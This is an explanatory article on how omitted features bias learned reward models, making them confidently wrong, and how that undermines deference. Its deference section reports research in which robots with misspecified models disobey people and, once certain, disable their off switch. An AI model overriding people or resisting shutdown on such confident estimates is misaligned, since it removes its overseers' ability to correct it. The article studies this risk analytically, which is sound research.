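# Omitted-variable bias in learned models of human preferences and its effect on deference

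## How a system learns preferences and decides when to defer

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose, rate or correct. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down, for example to train a chatbot to give better answers or to teach a robot arm how its owner likes a cup carried. The result is usually a reward model, a learned function that scores options by how much it predicts people will prefer them.

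Most reward models describe an option by a limited set of features, which are measurable properties such as an answer's thoroughness. People may also care about something outside that set. In regression, when a missing feature is correlated with an included one, the included feature's weight is wrong because it contains part of the missing feature's effect. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. In a preference model it can do more damage than a bad estimate usually does, because some systems use their estimate of what people want to decide whether to follow people's instructions.

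### Value as a weighted sum

The simplest reward model is linear. Each feature has a weight, written θ, which is how much one unit of the feature adds to an option's value. The value of the option is the sum of weight times feature. Suppose people judge an assistant's answers on thoroughness and accuracy, each marked out of five, and a point of accuracy matters to them twice as much as a point of thoroughness:

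$$V = 1 \times \text{thoroughness} + 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

If people judge an answer by adding its thoroughness score to twice its accuracy score, a long, careless answer with 3 for thoroughness and 1 for accuracy is worth 5. A short, careful answer with 1 for thoroughness and 3 for accuracy is worth 7, so they prefer the short one. An assistant whose model leaves out accuracy can compare the two answers only by their thoroughness scores.

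People still build linear rewards, though they may look too crude for current use. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) take a driving task and reduce aims like avoiding traffic and driving smoothly to four: less time, less cost, fewer collisions, and less passenger discomfort. They then look for a measurable proxy for each, such as trip duration in seconds for time or peak acceleration for collisions. They argue that a linear reward is easy to compute with and easy to read, and that a designer who needs a nonlinear relationship can build it into the features. The reward therefore depends heavily on which features the designer includes.

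### Ratings and comparisons

The weights come from data, mostly of two kinds. With ratings, a person gives each answer a number, and the designer can fit the weights by ordinary linear regression. With pairwise comparisons, the person sees two answers and picks one. Comparisons are much more common in practice. The usual reason given is that people find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to assign calibrated scores (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). Choosing is also easier than writing the ideal answer (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*).

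A comparison contains no number, so the designer needs a rule that links values to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which economists know as the logit:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V_A - V_B)}}$$

Here β is the person's rationality, meaning how closely their choices follow their preferences. The formula describes a noisily rational person, who usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when the two are close. In the example above, the short answer is better by 2. People pick it 88% of the time with β = 1 and 73% of the time with β = 0.5. At β = 0 they pick each answer half the time, and as β grows their mistakes approach zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes fitting the formula to data as logistic regression on reward differences.

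Comparisons can't determine the zero point or the scale of the values. The model's predictions stay the same if we add a constant to every score, because only differences enter the formula, or if we double every weight and halve β. To set the scale, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, fix the length of the weight vector, while many others set β to 1. A model with small weights and a model of erratic people can therefore be the same model in different notation. This matters because a missing feature can make people look more erratic than they are.

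Papers define β in opposite ways, so it is easy to read a result backwards. Bobu and colleagues use it as above, where 0 means a person chooses at random and infinity means they choose perfectly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) divides by β instead of multiplying, so 0 means perfect choice and infinity means random choice. The β = 2 in its simulations is 0.5 in the notation here. Econometricians often write β for the weights themselves.

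*Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Train's textbook on choice models, attributes the noise to factors that affect a choice but that the researcher cannot see. If the researcher could see every factor, the choice would be fully determined, so the probability reflects what the researcher cannot see. If the unseen part follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, the result is the formula above.

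On this reading, choice noise is the part of people's choices that the model cannot explain and treats as random, though some of it may reflect good reasons. If a designer leaves accuracy out of the model, its effect on people's choices becomes part of the noise. The basic formula assumes that the noise is unrelated to the features in the model, but this assumption fails if thoroughness is one of those features, because thorough answers are often accurate too.

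### What the system treats as possible

A hypothesis space is the set of all preference functions that a system treats as possible. For example, an assistant might score answers on thoroughness alone, with a possible weight of −1, 0 or 1. Before seeing any data, the system assigns a probability to each weight, such as one third, and these probabilities form the prior. Each observed choice then raises the probability of the weights that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others, which produces the posterior.

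Suppose a person picks an answer that is one point more thorough than its rival. With β = 1, the probability of that choice is 0.27, 0.50 or 0.73 under the three weights, so the posterior on a weight of 1 rises from 0.33 to 0.49. After ten such choices it is 0.98, and the system has almost no parameter uncertainty (doubt about the weights) left.

Now suppose that people also care about accuracy, as in the formula for V. Then no single weight on thoroughness can explain their choices. They prefer the short, careful answer to the long, careless one, which requires a negative weight, but they prefer the long, careless answer to one that is short and equally careless, which requires a positive weight. The model is misspecified, meaning that its hypothesis space doesn't contain people's true preferences.

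The posterior alone does not reveal when every hypothesis on the list is wrong. Its probabilities always add up to one over those hypotheses, so evidence against one shifts probability to the others. Bobu and colleagues point out that such methods look for the correct hypothesis without checking whether the list contains one. In one of their examples, a robot arm moves cups from a shelf to a table. Its model of the person's preferences has three features, which are the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. The person giving the demonstration wants the cup kept away from their own body, and no weighting of the three features can express that.

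More data does not correct a misspecified model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training picks the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs that people compared. Closeness here means low Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the model can represent the true scores, training on enough data finds them. Otherwise, training settles on the best-fitting wrong scores, which statisticians call the pseudo-true value. That value depends on which pairs are in the data, so two teams with the same features and users could end up with different weights.

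In Shi and Knox's noise-free procedure, each question cuts the region of possible weights roughly in half, and some weights remain whichever way the person answers. They present this lack of contradictions as an advantage, which it is when the features are complete. But the region would shrink in the same way even if none of the weights in it were right.

A missing feature is only one way a preference model can be misspecified. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. A model that treats her as rational apart from random slips assigns a very high probability, after six days, to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model treats the whole episode as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly its starting value. A second model, which allows for procrastination,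 never assigns a high probability to her not caring. The first model had an adequate list of what Alice might want but a wrong theory of how she acts, and this led to the same pattern of unwarranted confidence that a missing feature produces.

### Features that a network learns for itself

Everything so far assumes that somebody wrote the list of features. In much of robotics, the designer supplies the features and the robot learns only their weights. But in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on how robots represent their tasks and judged it unrealistic to specify in advance every feature that may matter to a person.

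The reward models behind chatbots have no such list. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a typical one as a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Sun and van der Schaar write the common linear version as a weighted sum over the language model's internal representation of the text. The last step is the same arithmetic as before, but the features come from training, have no names, and are far more numerous.

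Even a large network can leave out something that matters to people, because it learns from comparisons only the distinctions that they reveal. If nearly all the thorough answers in the training data are also accurate, a score based on thoroughness alone fits almost as well as one based on both thoroughness and accuracy. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes reward models that rely on distractors, features that happen to accompany the preferred option, and then fail when those features change or disappear. In chatbots, the usual distractors are a response's length and style, which *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats as features that can raise the score without raising the true reward.

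The people who supply the comparisons can also cause an omission. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A labeller who cannot check an answer cannot mark it down for being false, so accuracy is missing from the data no matter how much the labeller cares about it.

The omitted variable may also be the user's identity. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A reward model without information about the user can pick the majority's answer and displease the other 49% every time, or alternate and displease everyone about half the time. They propose learning a common set of features from many people's comparisons and then fitting separate weights for each person.

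A robot with three features cannot represent a fourth, whereas a large network may well carry information about accuracy and still produce a score that does not depend on it. Strictly speaking, only the robot has an omitted feature. But if the network's score does not respond to accuracy, the effect on its users is the same as on the robot's, at least until further training brings the information into use. The 2020 paper on the robot arm already noted that any model, hand-built or learned, could fail to capture the motive behind some human actions.

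### Deference

Deference means following a person's instruction or accepting their veto when the system's own estimate favours another action. Milli and colleagues use a broader term, obedience, for the probability that a robot follows the order it receives, which includes orders to do what the robot would have done anyway.

Hardly anyone wants a system to defer without limit. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should yield when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. They define the autonomy advantage as the expected extra value a system gains for the person by acting on its own estimate of what the person wants instead of following orders. This advantage is zero for a robot that always obeys and can be negative for one with a bad model of the person.

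A system built to serve someone's preferences can have reason to defer even when its own estimate of them disagrees, because a person's objection is evidence about what that person wants. If the system is unsure what the person wants, it can learn from the objection. A system that is already sure has little to learn, and if it also expects people to make mistakes, it will tend to attribute the objection to error. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized this reasoning, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

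If a system defers because of doubt, it matters whether that doubt goes away for good reasons. In the thoroughness example, ten choices removed most of the doubt, and they would have done so whether or not people cared about accuracy. So the first question is when a model that leaves out something people care about becomes confidently wrong, meaning that it has little parameter uncertainty but its weights are far from the true ones.

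It is also unclear whether a wider hypothesis space reliably makes a system more cautious. Simulations by Milli and colleagues suggest that it does, since robots that lacked features obeyed less than they should have and robots with superfluous features obeyed more. They advise designers to err on the side of including too many features, but their evidence comes from simulated people and from robots that all estimated the weights in the same way.

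## Calculating what a missing feature does to the learned weights

The error in the learned weights depends on how much people care about the missing feature and how strongly it correlates with the features in the model. When people give ratings, a few lines of algebra give the exact error. When they make comparisons instead, omitting the feature also shrinks the weights, even if it is unrelated to the other features.

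### The formula for ratings

Take the assistant again, and suppose people rate its answers one at a time:

$$\text{rating} = \theta_1 \times \text{thoroughness} + \theta_2 \times \text{accuracy} + \text{noise}$$

To keep constants out of the algebra, measure everything as a distance from its average. Thoroughness and accuracy tend to go together, and a straight line can describe how:

$$\text{accuracy} = \delta \times \text{thoroughness} + \text{remainder}$$

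The slope δ is how much accuracy rises, on average, when thoroughness rises by one point. It equals the covariance of the two features divided by the variance of thoroughness. The remainder is whatever thoroughness does not predict about accuracy, so it is uncorrelated with thoroughness. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

$$\text{rating} = (\theta_1 + \theta_2\,\delta) \times \text{thoroughness} + (\theta_2 \times \text{remainder} + \text{noise})$$

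A model that sees only thoroughness has one weight to fit. Nothing in the second bracket is correlated with thoroughness, so the regression treats all of it as noise, and the weight it finds is the first bracket:

$$\text{learned weight} = \text{true weight} + (\text{omitted weight} \times \text{slope of the omitted feature on the included one})$$

In the running example, the true weights are 1 for thoroughness and 2 for accuracy, and the noise has variance 1. If both features also have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the slope from regressing accuracy on thoroughness is 0.5. A model that omits accuracy therefore learns a weight on thoroughness of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0, twice the true weight. Collecting more ratings makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

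The formula implies that the learned weight is unbiased if the omitted feature is uncorrelated with the included one or has no effect of its own on the outcome, as Rubin states in *Controls*, a set of econometrics lecture slides. Otherwise, the direction of the bias depends on the signs of that correlation and that effect.

| | Omitted feature rises with the included one | Omitted feature falls as the included one rises |
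|---|---|---|
| People like the omitted feature | Learned weight too high | Learned weight too low |
| People dislike the omitted feature | Learned weight too low | Learned weight too high |

The error can be large enough to hide or reverse a preference. If the longer answers in the data had mostly come from a careless writer, so that the correlation was −0.5, the learned weight would be 1 − 1 = 0, and people would seem not to care about thoroughness. At −0.8, the learned weight would be −0.6, and the assistant would mark answers down for being thorough.

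With several features in the model, the slopes come from regressing the omitted feature on all of them at once. A feature can therefore get the wrong weight even when it is uncorrelated with the omitted one, and a designer who checks only that correlation will miss the error. Suppose the model also includes a formatting score with variance 1, which people don't care about. Its correlation is 0.5 with thoroughness and zero with accuracy. The learned weights are then 2.33 for thoroughness and −0.67 for formatting. Among equally thorough answers, the more heavily formatted ones are less accurate on average, so the model uses formatting as a sign of inaccuracy.

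### What years of schooling are worth

A standard real-world example from economics is estimating how much an extra year of schooling raises a person's wages. People who stay in school longer may also be more able or come from richer families, and might have earned more anyway. According to the table above, leaving out ability should make the estimated effect of schooling too large.

Rubin reproduces estimates from a textbook by Angrist and Pischke, based on a long-running American survey of young people. With no other variables in the regression, an additional year of schooling is associated with wages about 13.2% higher. Controlling for age barely changes this, to 13.1%. Adding parents' education and the person's own demographics lowers it to 11.4%, and adding the score on an armed forces aptitude test lowers it to 8.7%. The standard errors stayed below one percentage point throughout,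 so the precision of the first estimate gave no indication that adding controls would reduce it by about a third.

The true value isn't necessarily 8.7%. Rubin notes that the formula compares a short regression with a longer one, and neither necessarily measures cause and effect. Altonji, an economist who reviewed this literature, cites studies by Ashenfelter and Krueger and by Angrist and Krueger in which ordinary regression, if anything, understated the return to education. One explanation is that well-educated parents push their children to stay in school beyond the point where it pays. Omitting ability and omitting parental pressure would bias the estimate in opposite directions, so a researcher who knows only that a variable is missing can't be sure of the error's direction.

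### Why good predictions do not reveal the error

The usual check on a learned model is to hold back some of the data and see how well the model predicts it. In the running example, the wrong weight does better on this check. On held-back ratings from the same source, a thoroughness weight of 2.0 gives a mean squared error of 4, while the true weight of 1.0 gives 5. No weight on thoroughness alone predicts these ratings better than 2.0, because thorough answers in this data are also more accurate and people rate them higher.

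So a weight of 2.0 is right for predicting how people will rate an answer from its thoroughness, but wrong as an estimate of how much they value thoroughness. The difference matters when the data changes. If a new writer produces long answers that are no more accurate than short ones, the error with 2.0 rises to 6, while the error with 1.0 stays at 5. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) draws a similar lesson from studies of reward models, in which high accuracy on familiar comparisons did not guarantee good behaviour once the models were in use.

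In votes on real AI answers, the learned weights can change a lot while accuracy changes little. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users see answers from two anonymous models and pick one. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a term for each of the 116 AI models and features for how the answers looked. When bold text was the only formatting feature, an increase of one standard deviation in it was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning. When headers, lists, emoji and code blocks were added, that figure fell to 19.0%. The figure for headers fell from 22.3% to 9.1% and the one for lists from 16.8% to 6.6%, because answers with one kind of formatting tend to have the others.

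They then added length and measures of language, such as vocabulary variety, using the 127,092 votes that had all the measurements. The weight on bold nearly halved, with its figure falling from 20.4% to 11.0%, but accuracy improved by less than one percentage point. The model classified 63.5% of votes correctly with formatting alone, 63.7% with length added, and 64.2% with everything.

These accuracy figures come from the same votes that trained the model, so they are not a held-out test. Zilinskas and colleagues also warn that all the figures are associations. Stronger models may use bold text because they write clearer answers, in which case part of the weight on bold text reflects quality, as in the thoroughness example. When they removed the terms for which AI model wrote each answer, the figure for average sentence length rose from 2.3% to 23.7%, so most of the apparent preference for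 long sentences came from which models wrote them.

### Why comparisons shrink the weights

In a regression on ratings, leaving out an uncorrelated feature doesn't bias the learned weights. If thoroughness and accuracy were unrelated, the slope would be zero and the model would learn the correct weight of 1.0, though with more noise. When a model learns from comparisons instead, leaving out a feature can bias the weights even if that feature is uncorrelated with the others.

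To see why, write the choice between two answers in terms of their differences. A person picks answer A over answer B when

$$\theta_1 d_1 + \theta_2 d_2 + \varepsilon > 0$$

where d₁ is how much more thorough A is, d₂ is how much more accurate it is, and ε is the choice noise. If ε follows the logistic distribution with variance π²/3, about 3.29, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. Call the standard deviation of that noise C, which is about 1.81.

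As *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows for language model training, comparisons reveal only the reward gap divided by the noise scale. The fitting procedure therefore sets that scale in advance, by convention to C.

Now leave out accuracy, and suppose it is uncorrelated with thoroughness. The part of the choice that the model can't explain is θ₂d₂ + ε, and its variance is θ₂² var(d₂) + C². The fitting procedure still assumes a variance of C². To make the real noise fit the assumed size, it has to scale everything down, including the weight on thoroughness:

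$$\text{learned weight} = \text{true weight} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \theta_2^2\,\mathrm{var}(d_2)/C^2}}$$

This shrinking is called attenuation. In the running example with uncorrelated features, if each comparison uses two answers picked at random, the difference in accuracy has variance 2 and the factor is 1/√(1 + 8/3.29), or about 0.54. People whose true weight on thoroughness is 1 therefore appear to have a weight of about 0.54. If the designer instead fixes the weight at 1 and estimates the rationality β, the estimate is about 0.54, and people appear to choose more carelessly than they do.

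Lee (1980), in *Specification Error in Multinomial Logit Models*, showed that the included weights are unbiased if the omitted and included features are independent among cases with the same outcome, and that independence across all cases isn't enough. This condition is hard to meet. Even if thoroughness and accuracy are unrelated overall, they will be negatively related among winning answers, because an answer that won without being thorough was probably accurate. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, credits Yatchew and Griliches with the first straightforward derivation of the shrinking factor, which they gave in 1985 while addressing another subject.

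Cramer (2006) tested the formula by simulation in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*. Each sample had 3,000 observations of a yes-or-no choice that depended on two uncorrelated features, each with a weight of 1, and on logistic noise. The features and the noise all had the same variance, so the formula predicts that leaving out one feature multiplies the other's weight by about 0.70. Over 100 samples, the average estimate of the first weight was 1.000 with both features in the model and 0.664 with the second left out.

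The additional drop below 0.70 comes from the shape of the noise. The sum of a normally distributed feature and logistic noise is not logistically distributed, so the model's assumption about the noise is also slightly wrong. The effect was a few percent for most of the distributions Cramer tried, but an omitted feature that took two values equally often lowered the estimate to 0.606. Mood (2009), in *Logistic Regression*, found the same pattern in larger simulations. When the omitted weight was 0.5, 1 and 2, a true weight of 1 was estimated at 0.95, 0.84 and 0.61 respectively, each slightly below the formula's prediction.

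### What survives the shrinking

Cramer also calculated the first feature's average effect, which is the change in the probability of a "yes" per unit of the feature, averaged over the sample. It was 0.129 whether the model included both features or only the first. In a logit model, the effect in any single case is the weight times P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability, and P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half. A model that lacks a feature makes less extreme predictions. In one sample that Cramer describes in detail, the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.35 to 0.17. The resulting rise in P(1 − P) roughly offset the fall in the weight. Wooldridge had already proved an equivalent result for probit, a similar model that assumes normal noise, when the omitted feature is also normal. For logit, the evidence comes from Cramer's simulations.

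A designer can therefore trust a statement such as "people pick the more thorough answer 60% of the time" more than the weight used to calculate it, as long as the omitted feature is uncorrelated and there are two options. With more options, this may not hold. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) tested it in a model of how people in a social network choose which ties to form or drop. Leaving out a relevant variable shrank the weights by about a fifth. It shrank the average effects more, by 30.3% for the tendency to return a tie and 21.7% for the tendency to connect with friends of friends. This happened in every simulated dataset. That model has components that a preference model lacks, including a separate rate at which people reconsider their ties, so the effects may not shrink by the same amount in a preference model. But people who train chatbots sometimes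 ask for a choice among several answers, and they should not assume that Cramer's result applies to such choices.

Attenuation also leaves the ranking of options by the included features intact, because it multiplies every included weight by the same positive number. Cramer gives this as one reason the problem is harmless in marketing and finance, where a firm may only want to know which customers to approach first. The ratios between weights also stay the same, so a model can still show correctly that people care twice as much about politeness as about brevity.

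When a feature is missing, the learned weights can't be reliably compared between groups. Suppose one group of users puts a weight of 2 on accuracy, another puts 0.5, and both put 1 on thoroughness. If accuracy is missing from the model and uncorrelated with thoroughness, the formula gives learned thoroughness weights of 0.54 for the first group and 0.93 for the second. The first group appears to care much less about thoroughness, but the groups differ only in how much they care about accuracy. Mood warns sociologists against comparing logit weights across groups, samples or periods for this reason, even when every model has the same variables.

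### When both effects occur together

An omitted feature in a preference model will often be correlated with an included one. *Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models* traced the resulting change in the weights to both the correlation between features and the altered noise. In Mood's formula, the combined result is the biased weight from the ratings case times an attenuation factor, which depends only on the part of the omitted feature that the included one doesn't predict.

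For the running example, with a correlation of 0.5 and random pairs of answers, the biased weight is again 2.0. The remainder has variance 1.5, so the attenuation factor is 1/√(1 + 6/3.29), or about 0.60. The product is 1.19, though the learned weight is probably nearer 1.1 in practice because of the shape of the noise. This is close to the true weight of 1.0 only because two errors nearly cancel.

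Adding a third feature shows that the distortion is still there. Suppose the model also includes politeness, which has a true weight of 1 and is uncorrelated with the other two features. Attenuation lowers its learned weight to about 0.60, and there is no correlation with the missing feature to raise it. The model now gives thoroughness twice the weight of politeness, although people value them equally. The ratios between weights are therefore more useful than the size of any single weight when checking a model trained on comparisons.

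### Correcting for quality in television choices

In *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, Petrin and Train (2009) studied how 11,810 American households in 172 local markets chose between an aerial, basic cable, premium cable and a satellite dish. The data included prices and some attributes, such as the number of channels, but not the quality of the programmes. The weight on price should be negative, but omitting programme quality should push it upwards, because better programming raises demand and usually costs more.

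Without correction for the missing feature, the price weight was −0.02 for the lowest of five income groups and positive for the three highest, as if those households preferred to pay more. With the correction, the weight was about −0.10 for the lowest group and negative for every group. Households were much more sensitive to price than the uncorrected model implied.

Petrin and Train corrected for this in two ways. Their own method, the control function, first uses a regression to predict each cable price from the attributes in the data and the prices the same company charges in other markets. The residual is the difference between the actual price and the prediction. A price above the prediction suggests that the service has something attractive that the data doesn't record, so the residual can stand in for the missing quality. They added the residual to the choice model as a feature. Its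 weight was positive, as it should be if the residual reflects quality, and the price weight no longer absorbed the effect of the missing quality.

The other method, which Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes developed, gives each television option in each market its own constant. The constant absorbs everything that is the same for all households in that market, measured or not. The procedure sets it so that the predicted market shares match the real ones. A second regression then separates the effect of price from the rest of the constant, again using prices in other markets. This gave a price weight of −0.09 for the lowest income group, close to the control function's −0.10.

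The agreement is reassuring, but both methods use prices from other markets and depend on the assumption that those prices reflect the company's costs, not a shared surge in demand such as one caused by a national advertising campaign. Petrin and Train call this kind of evidence widely used but controversial. Their earlier paper, *Control Function Corrections for Unobserved Factors in Differentiated Product Models* (2006), compared the two methods on data about cars, cable television and margarine. The uncorrected estimates were biased upwards in all three.

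The direction of the bias is sometimes harder to predict. Petrin and Train note that if the missing variable is advertising, firms might raise prices when they advertise, because demand is up, or lower them as part of a sale. The correction also left fewer weights statistically significant, and they say the uncorrected model gives "a false sense of precision". To correct a thoroughness weight in the same way, a designer would need something that changes how thorough answers are without changing how accurate they are.

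### A wrong weight and an absent one

Omitting a feature does harm in two ways. It can distort the learned weights, and it leaves the feature's value out of the score. The second harm occurs whether or not the feature is correlated with anything.

Suppose people give ratings, and thoroughness and accuracy are uncorrelated. The model then learns the correct thoroughness weight, 1.0, but it still ranks the long, careless answer above the short, careful one that people prefer. If both features are normally distributed, ranking two random answers by thoroughness matches people's true preference about 65% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, the model learns the wrong weight, 2.0, but the match rate rises to 77% because thoroughness now helps predict accuracy.

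The size of the weight does not affect either percentage, since any positive weight on a single feature ranks answers in the same order. A distorted weight does harm when the assistant must weigh thoroughness against something else. Suppose one more point of thoroughness takes reading time worth 1.5 points. At the true weight of 1.0, an addition that makes the answer more thorough but no more accurate is not worth the time, but an assistant that has learned a weight of 2.0 would make it anyway.

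The two harms also need different remedies. Petrin and Train recovered a plausible price weight without measuring programme quality. A similar correction might bring the weight on thoroughness back to 1.0, but an assistant that scored answers on thoroughness alone still could not tell true answers from false ones. Its mean squared error in predicting ratings would also rise from 4 to 5 on data like its training data, so a team that judged the correction by predictive accuracy would probably undo it.

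## Measuring how confident the model becomes

A wrong weight does less harm if its margin of error is wide, because a system can then allow for the chance that the weight is wrong. But the usual margin of error measures only how much an estimate would vary if people supplied new data of the same kind. It shrinks as data accumulate, even if the model lacks a feature that people care about.

### Ten thousand ratings of the same kind

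In the running example with ratings, the true weight on thoroughness is 1.0, but a model that leaves out accuracy learns 2.0. This model's unexplained variance is 4, of which 1 is noise in people's ratings and 3 comes from the part of accuracy that thoroughness doesn't predict (that part's variance, 0.75, times the squared accuracy weight, 4). Because thoroughness has variance 1, the standard error of the learned weight is 2 divided by the square root of the number of ratings.

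| Ratings | Standard error | 95% interval | Distance to the true weight | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.61 to 2.39 | 5 standard errors | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.96 to 2.04 | 50 standard errors | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1.996 to 2.004 | 500 standard errors | 4 |

The table lists the estimate as exactly 2.0, though estimates from real samples would scatter around that value by about one standard error. A Bayesian system with a vague prior gets nearly the same figures, with its posterior standard deviation in place of the standard error.

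Suppose again that one more point of thoroughness takes reading time worth 1.5 points. At the true weight of 1.0, the extra point isn't worth the time. But after 100 ratings, the system assigns a 99.4% probability that it is, and after 10,000, the probability is practically 1.

### Why the posterior settles on a wrong value

Given enough data, the posterior usually piles up on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the truth, even if no hypothesis on the list is true. The measure of closeness is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P\* is the real distribution of the data and P_θ is the one that a hypothesis θ predicts, the divergence is

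$$D(P^*\,\|\,P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P^*}\left[\log \frac{p^*(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\right]$$

For each outcome, the fraction compares the real probability with the one that θ predicted, and the formula averages its logarithm over the outcomes that really occur. The divergence is zero if θ predicts every probability correctly and positive otherwise. The best-fitting value θ\* is the one that minimizes it, and the convergence result is that, for any distance ε > 0,

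$$\Pi\big(|\theta-\theta^*|>\varepsilon \;\big|\; y_1,\dots,y_n\big)\to 0 \quad \text{as } n\to\infty$$

where Π is the posterior probability. If the true weights aren't on the list, the posterior becomes just as narrow around something else.

This happens because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses grows with each observation by a roughly constant amount, equal to the difference between their divergences. In the running example, the mean squared error is 4 with a weight of 2.0 and 5 with a weight of 1.0. If the model uses the correct noise variance, 4, each rating adds on average (5 − 4)/(2 × 4) = 0.125 to the log odds in favour of 2.0. After 100 ratings the total is 12.5, or odds of about 270,000 to 1 against the true weight of 1.0. The prior can delay this but not prevent it. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*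 (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the prior's influence diminishes as data accumulate, and the posterior then follows the likelihood.

*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) traces the non-Bayesian version of this result to Huber, who proved in 1967 that maximum likelihood estimates converge even when the model is wrong. In 1972, Akaike pointed out that they converge to the value with the smallest divergence. Berk studied the Bayesian version in 1966 and again in 1970.

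Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended Berk's result to models with infinitely many parameters and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. Their theorem mainly requires that the prior put enough probability near the best-fitting value and that the model not be too complex for the amount of data. If several values fit equally well, the posterior need not concentrate on just one of them.

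### A perfect fit with the wrong meaning

The divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts choices, which can be a poor guide to how well it describes values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small errors in how it represents the plan might bring it below 99%, and the wrong model would then fit better.

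In the running example, the model can fit the ratings perfectly. If thoroughness and accuracy are jointly normal, ratings of equally thorough answers follow a normal distribution with variance 4, and their average rises by 2.0 for each point of thoroughness. The divergence is therefore zero at a weight of 2.0. No test of how well the model fits these ratings could detect the missing feature, however many ratings people supplied.

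In *Misspecification in Econometrics*, Armstrong (2025) defines a model as misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution of the data, or if the assumptions that made a parameter worth knowing are false. The second condition applies to the thoroughness weight, which predicts ratings but doesn't measure what people would gain from a more thorough answer.

Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example of a lifelong smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across many hypothetical situations, so standard methods would adopt it even with unlimited data from those situations. The theory could still be false, because Bob may smoke only out of addiction.

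### Correcting the width but not the location

The model's standard error is 0.02 only if it estimates the noise correctly. Suppose a designer measured people's rating noise in a separate study, correctly found a variance of 1, and fixed the model's noise variance at that value. This would be too low, because the variance the model can't explain also includes variation from the omitted variable. With 10,000 ratings, the model's standard error would be 0.01, though the learned weight would still vary by 0.02 from sample to sample. The model's 95% interval would contain even the best-fitting wrong value, 2.0, only about 67% of the time.

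Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, use almost the same example, a normal model with its variance wrongly fixed at 1, to illustrate a general result. In large samples, the posterior of a misspecified model is approximately normal around the maximum likelihood estimate, but its width may be wrong by any factor. For a single weight, the two variances are

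$$\text{posterior variance} \approx \frac{1}{nV}, \qquad \text{sampling variance} \approx \frac{J}{nV^2}$$

V measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves at its peak, and J is the variance across observations of the log-likelihood's slope at that point. In a correctly specified model, V and J are equal, so the two formulas agree. With the noise variance fixed at 1, V is 1 and J is 4, so the posterior variance is 1/n and the sampling variance is 4/n.

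With several weights, V and J become matrices, and J stands between two copies of the inverse of V, so statisticians call the formula for sampling variance the sandwich formula. The square root of that variance is called a robust standard error. Using the robust standard error raises the reported error from 0.01 to the correct 0.02, but the interval is still centred on 2.0, and the true weight is 50 standard errors from the estimate instead of 100. Freedman argues in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009) that if a model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may help with the variance but ignores bias, and the parameters may mean little except as descriptive statistics.

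A gap between the ordinary and robust standard errors suggests a misspecified model, but comparing them can miss omitted-variable bias. In the running example, the two differ only if the model fixes the noise variance at the wrong value. If the model instead estimates the variance from the ratings, V and J are both 1/4 and both standard errors are 0.02, even though the weight is twice what it should be.

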